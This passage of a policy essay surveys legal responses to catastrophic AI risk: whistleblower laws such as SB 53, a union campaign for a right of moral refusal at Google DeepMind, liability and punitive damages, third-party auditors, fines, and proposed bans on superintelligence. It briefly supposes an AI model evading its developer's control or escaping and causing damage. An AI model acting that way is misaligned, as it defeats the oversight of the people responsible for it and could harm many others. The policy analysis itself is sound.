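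SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The definition includes a model evading its developer's control. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) confirms that staff can report such dangers as well as violations of the law, so a danger need not be illegal to be reported. But according to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers removed contractors from the act's whistleblower protections. Luskin's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) welcomes the secure reporting channels and workplace notices about employees' rights, but finds the protections inadequate.

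The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, so an employee can report a failure to do so as a breach of the law. The proposed American act would cover dangers even when they break no law, and would offer reinstatement and double back pay to people who suffered retaliation. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

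None of these rules would have helped Jacob Coxon much. He trained models rather than managing risks, so SB 53's special protections probably did not cover him. He also went straight to the public, and he warned about incentives rather than a specific danger. The laws protect people who know about a bad test result much better than people who think the whole AI race is a mistake.

### A right to refuse

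Employees who refuse to help create a danger usually have less protection than those who report it. Most American companies can dismiss employees for any reason the law does not forbid. California forbids dismissing someone for refusing to break the law, but this does not cover refusing to train a more capable model, because training one is legal. Federal labour law protects some joint protests over working conditions, but it excludes supervisors, and companies can often hire permanent replacements for strikers.

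In Britain an employer can usually dismiss someone fairly for refusing a reasonable and lawful instruction. An exception covers employees who take appropriate steps to protect themselves or others from serious and imminent danger, but a training run that might cause a catastrophe in three years would probably not count as such a danger. In 2009 a British tribunal accepted that a belief in man-made climate change could count as a protected philosophical belief. A researcher might make the same argument about superintelligence, but could not count on winning.

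Staff at Google DeepMind in London have made demands that include a written "right of moral refusal" for certain projects and an independent ethics body, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). In early May 2026, 98% of the votes cast by the union's members at the company supported seeking recognition. This is weak evidence of what DeepMind's staff as a whole think, because only union members voted and the union did not publish how many did.

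The campaign also raised the possibility of research strikes, in which staff would stop work on core products such as the Gemini assistant (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Liguori thinks AI companies could not withstand such strikes because their systems need continuous maintenance, though she told Steinhorn that she was not suggesting one was close.

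On 19 May Google rejected voluntary recognition but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service. The talks did not satisfy the organisers, so the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee in November. By early December the staff had not voted, but they expected a ballot in the coming months. Bot Mutiny reports that the company would have to respect the result. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that another union, Prospect, can now recruit inside Google's offices under a new law on access to workplaces.

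Winning the ballot would not give anyone a right to refuse. When the committee orders an employer to recognise a union, the law requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holiday, unless both sides agree to discuss more. *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (Alliance News, 2026) reports that Google used exactly those words when it turned the unions down. The union would therefore have to persuade Google to add a refusal clause, possibly by threatening to strike. British law protects strikes that are mainly about employment matters, such as workers' duties, but not purely political ones, so a strike for a refusal clause would be more likely to be protected than a strike to make Google cancel a Pentagon contract.

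The clause would also need to define clearly what work staff could refuse. British law has allowed medical staff to refuse to take part in abortions since 1967, but in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that this did not cover two midwives who objected to supervising colleagues involved in abortions. An AI company would have similar disputes over engineers who don't train models but maintain the chips used to train them.

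Even so, a good clause could make a norm of refusal much easier to start. In the earlier example, a researcher lost 10 points by refusing and 15 points, through shame, by working while colleagues refused. If the shame grows in proportion to the share of colleagues who refuse, the researcher will join them only once two-thirds have refused. If the clause means that refusers lose only 2 points, about 13% is enough. The company could still give the work to someone else, and no clause can guarantee a refuser's next promotion.

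### Making companies pay for accidents

Liability law makes a company pay for harm it causes to others, which reduces the externality that leads it to spend too little on safety. Suppose an accident would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $100 billion, and a $2 billion precaution would lower the chance of it by five percentage points. Without liability, the precaution saves the company an expected $0.5 billion, so the company doesn't take it. If the company had to pay for all the harm, the precaution would save it an expected $5.5 billion, well over the $2 billion price.

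Liability stops working when the harm is much larger than the company's value. Suppose another $2 billion precaution lowers the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $100 billion to society. A company worth $1.5 trillion cannot lose more than that, so the precaution is worth only $1.5 billion to the company, less than its $2 billion cost. A liability law also adds almost nothing to the company's reasons to be careful, because the catastrophe would probably destroy its value even without lawsuits, and nobody could sue if a superintelligence killed everyone.

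The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would let courts add punitive damages when a small accident could have been a catastrophe. For example, if an escaped AI agent did $100 million of damage but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 trillion, a court could add $10 billion. The company would pay for part of the larger risk before a catastrophe left it unable to pay. But juries would have to estimate the chance of something that never happened. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in this example they are a hundred times as large, so the proposal would probably need new legislation.

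Insurers could also make companies more careful by inspecting them and charging more for riskier work. Lawmakers could require AI companies to buy insurance, but Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. Since 1957, plant operators have had both insurance and a limit on their liability, and they now share a fund that brings the total cover to about $16 billion. The limit helped make the industry insurable, but it weakens the deterrent against the worst accidents because operators owe nothing beyond it.

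Victims of AI accidents can already sue under ordinary negligence law, but they may have to prove that the company was careless with a system they have no right to examine. From 9 December 2026, new European rules will treat software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective product will not have to prove carelessness, but will still have to show that the defect caused the harm. The rules cover only individuals, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use them to recover its losses from a break-in.

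### Auditors and small fines

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on inspection instead of compensation. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so companies may choose their auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

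A company that broke the voluntary accord would risk angering a government that is also a large customer. A company can easily ignore or close an internal safety team, as OpenAI did with its superintelligence alignment team. An outside auditor is more independent but still wants the client to hire it again.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested reforms to pollution audits at 473 factories in Gujarat, India, that already had to hire auditors. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The same reforms might well improve AI audits, though measuring pollution is much easier than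 measuring whether a model would act against its developer.

State laws also rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 is the successor to a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) explains that SB 53 requires certain developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models before releasing them, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office and report critical safety incidents. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly calls this "a very light-touch approach". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar.

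The maximum fine in SB 53 fell from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was before lawmakers. Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes. The European AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. A fine of that size would be enough to influence a decision about a release.

SB 53 lets the state fine a company that breaks its own published framework. This gives safety promises some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, and they can still revise the framework if they publish their reasons. Lawmakers dropped a requirement that companies publish risk assessments of models they use only internally, and the state receives confidential summaries instead. A company might use an automated AI researcher internally for months before any release, so the public could learn less about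 the systems that matter most for superintelligence than about other models.

Disclosure rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors, because much of the cost of compliance does not depend on a company's size. A $20 million audit would cost Anthropic about 0.03% of its annual revenue, but it would cost a start-up that earns $100 million a fifth of its revenue. SB 53 reduces this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. State AI laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court.

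### Bans and agreed slowdowns

A ban would reduce the gain from racing rather than raise the cost of an accident. If no company could lawfully build or sell a superintelligence, investors would have much less reason to pay for one. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw such systems and others with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. An article in Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise some of today's AI. A definition that covered only finished superintelligence would be too narrow, because the ban might not apply until somebody had built one.

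The bill will also lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, known as recursive self-improvement, is a priority for the next Congress. This ban would more directly target the decision that worries many researchers. But companies already use AI for much of their programming, so lawmakers would have to specify how much human involvement is enough, and inspectors would need access to the companies' research to check compliance.

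AI companies that agreed to slow down without a ban could violate competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less. In 1978 an American society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument and said that only Congress could decide whether competition was bad for the public. Courts could reject the same safety argument from AI companies that jointly agreed to halt training, and private plaintiffs can recover triple damages in antitrust cases.

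Antitrust regulators have reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million after finding that they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. AI companies that met to discuss slowing capability work could agree to spend less on safety, or to keep prices high.

AI companies have lawful ways to slow down together. They can ask Congress for a common limit, as Amodei has done, or for an exemption from competition law. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can also approve certain voluntary agreements and give the participants a legal defence, as the government did for medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. Any of these would involve officials, but the leading companies would still know more than the officials and might shape the limits to suit themselves.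 A limit that applied only above a certain level of capability would at least let smaller companies catch up.

Foreign competition is a much stronger objection to a ban than to the other measures. Protecting whistleblowers barely slows a company down, and neither would a refusal clause that few people used. But if a foreign rival were six months behind, a one-year American ban would give it the lead. The United States could slow the rival by restricting its supply of chips, or write a ban that took effect only once China had adopted an equivalent one. The second option would be a conditional pledge between governments, and China could block it by not adopting a ban.
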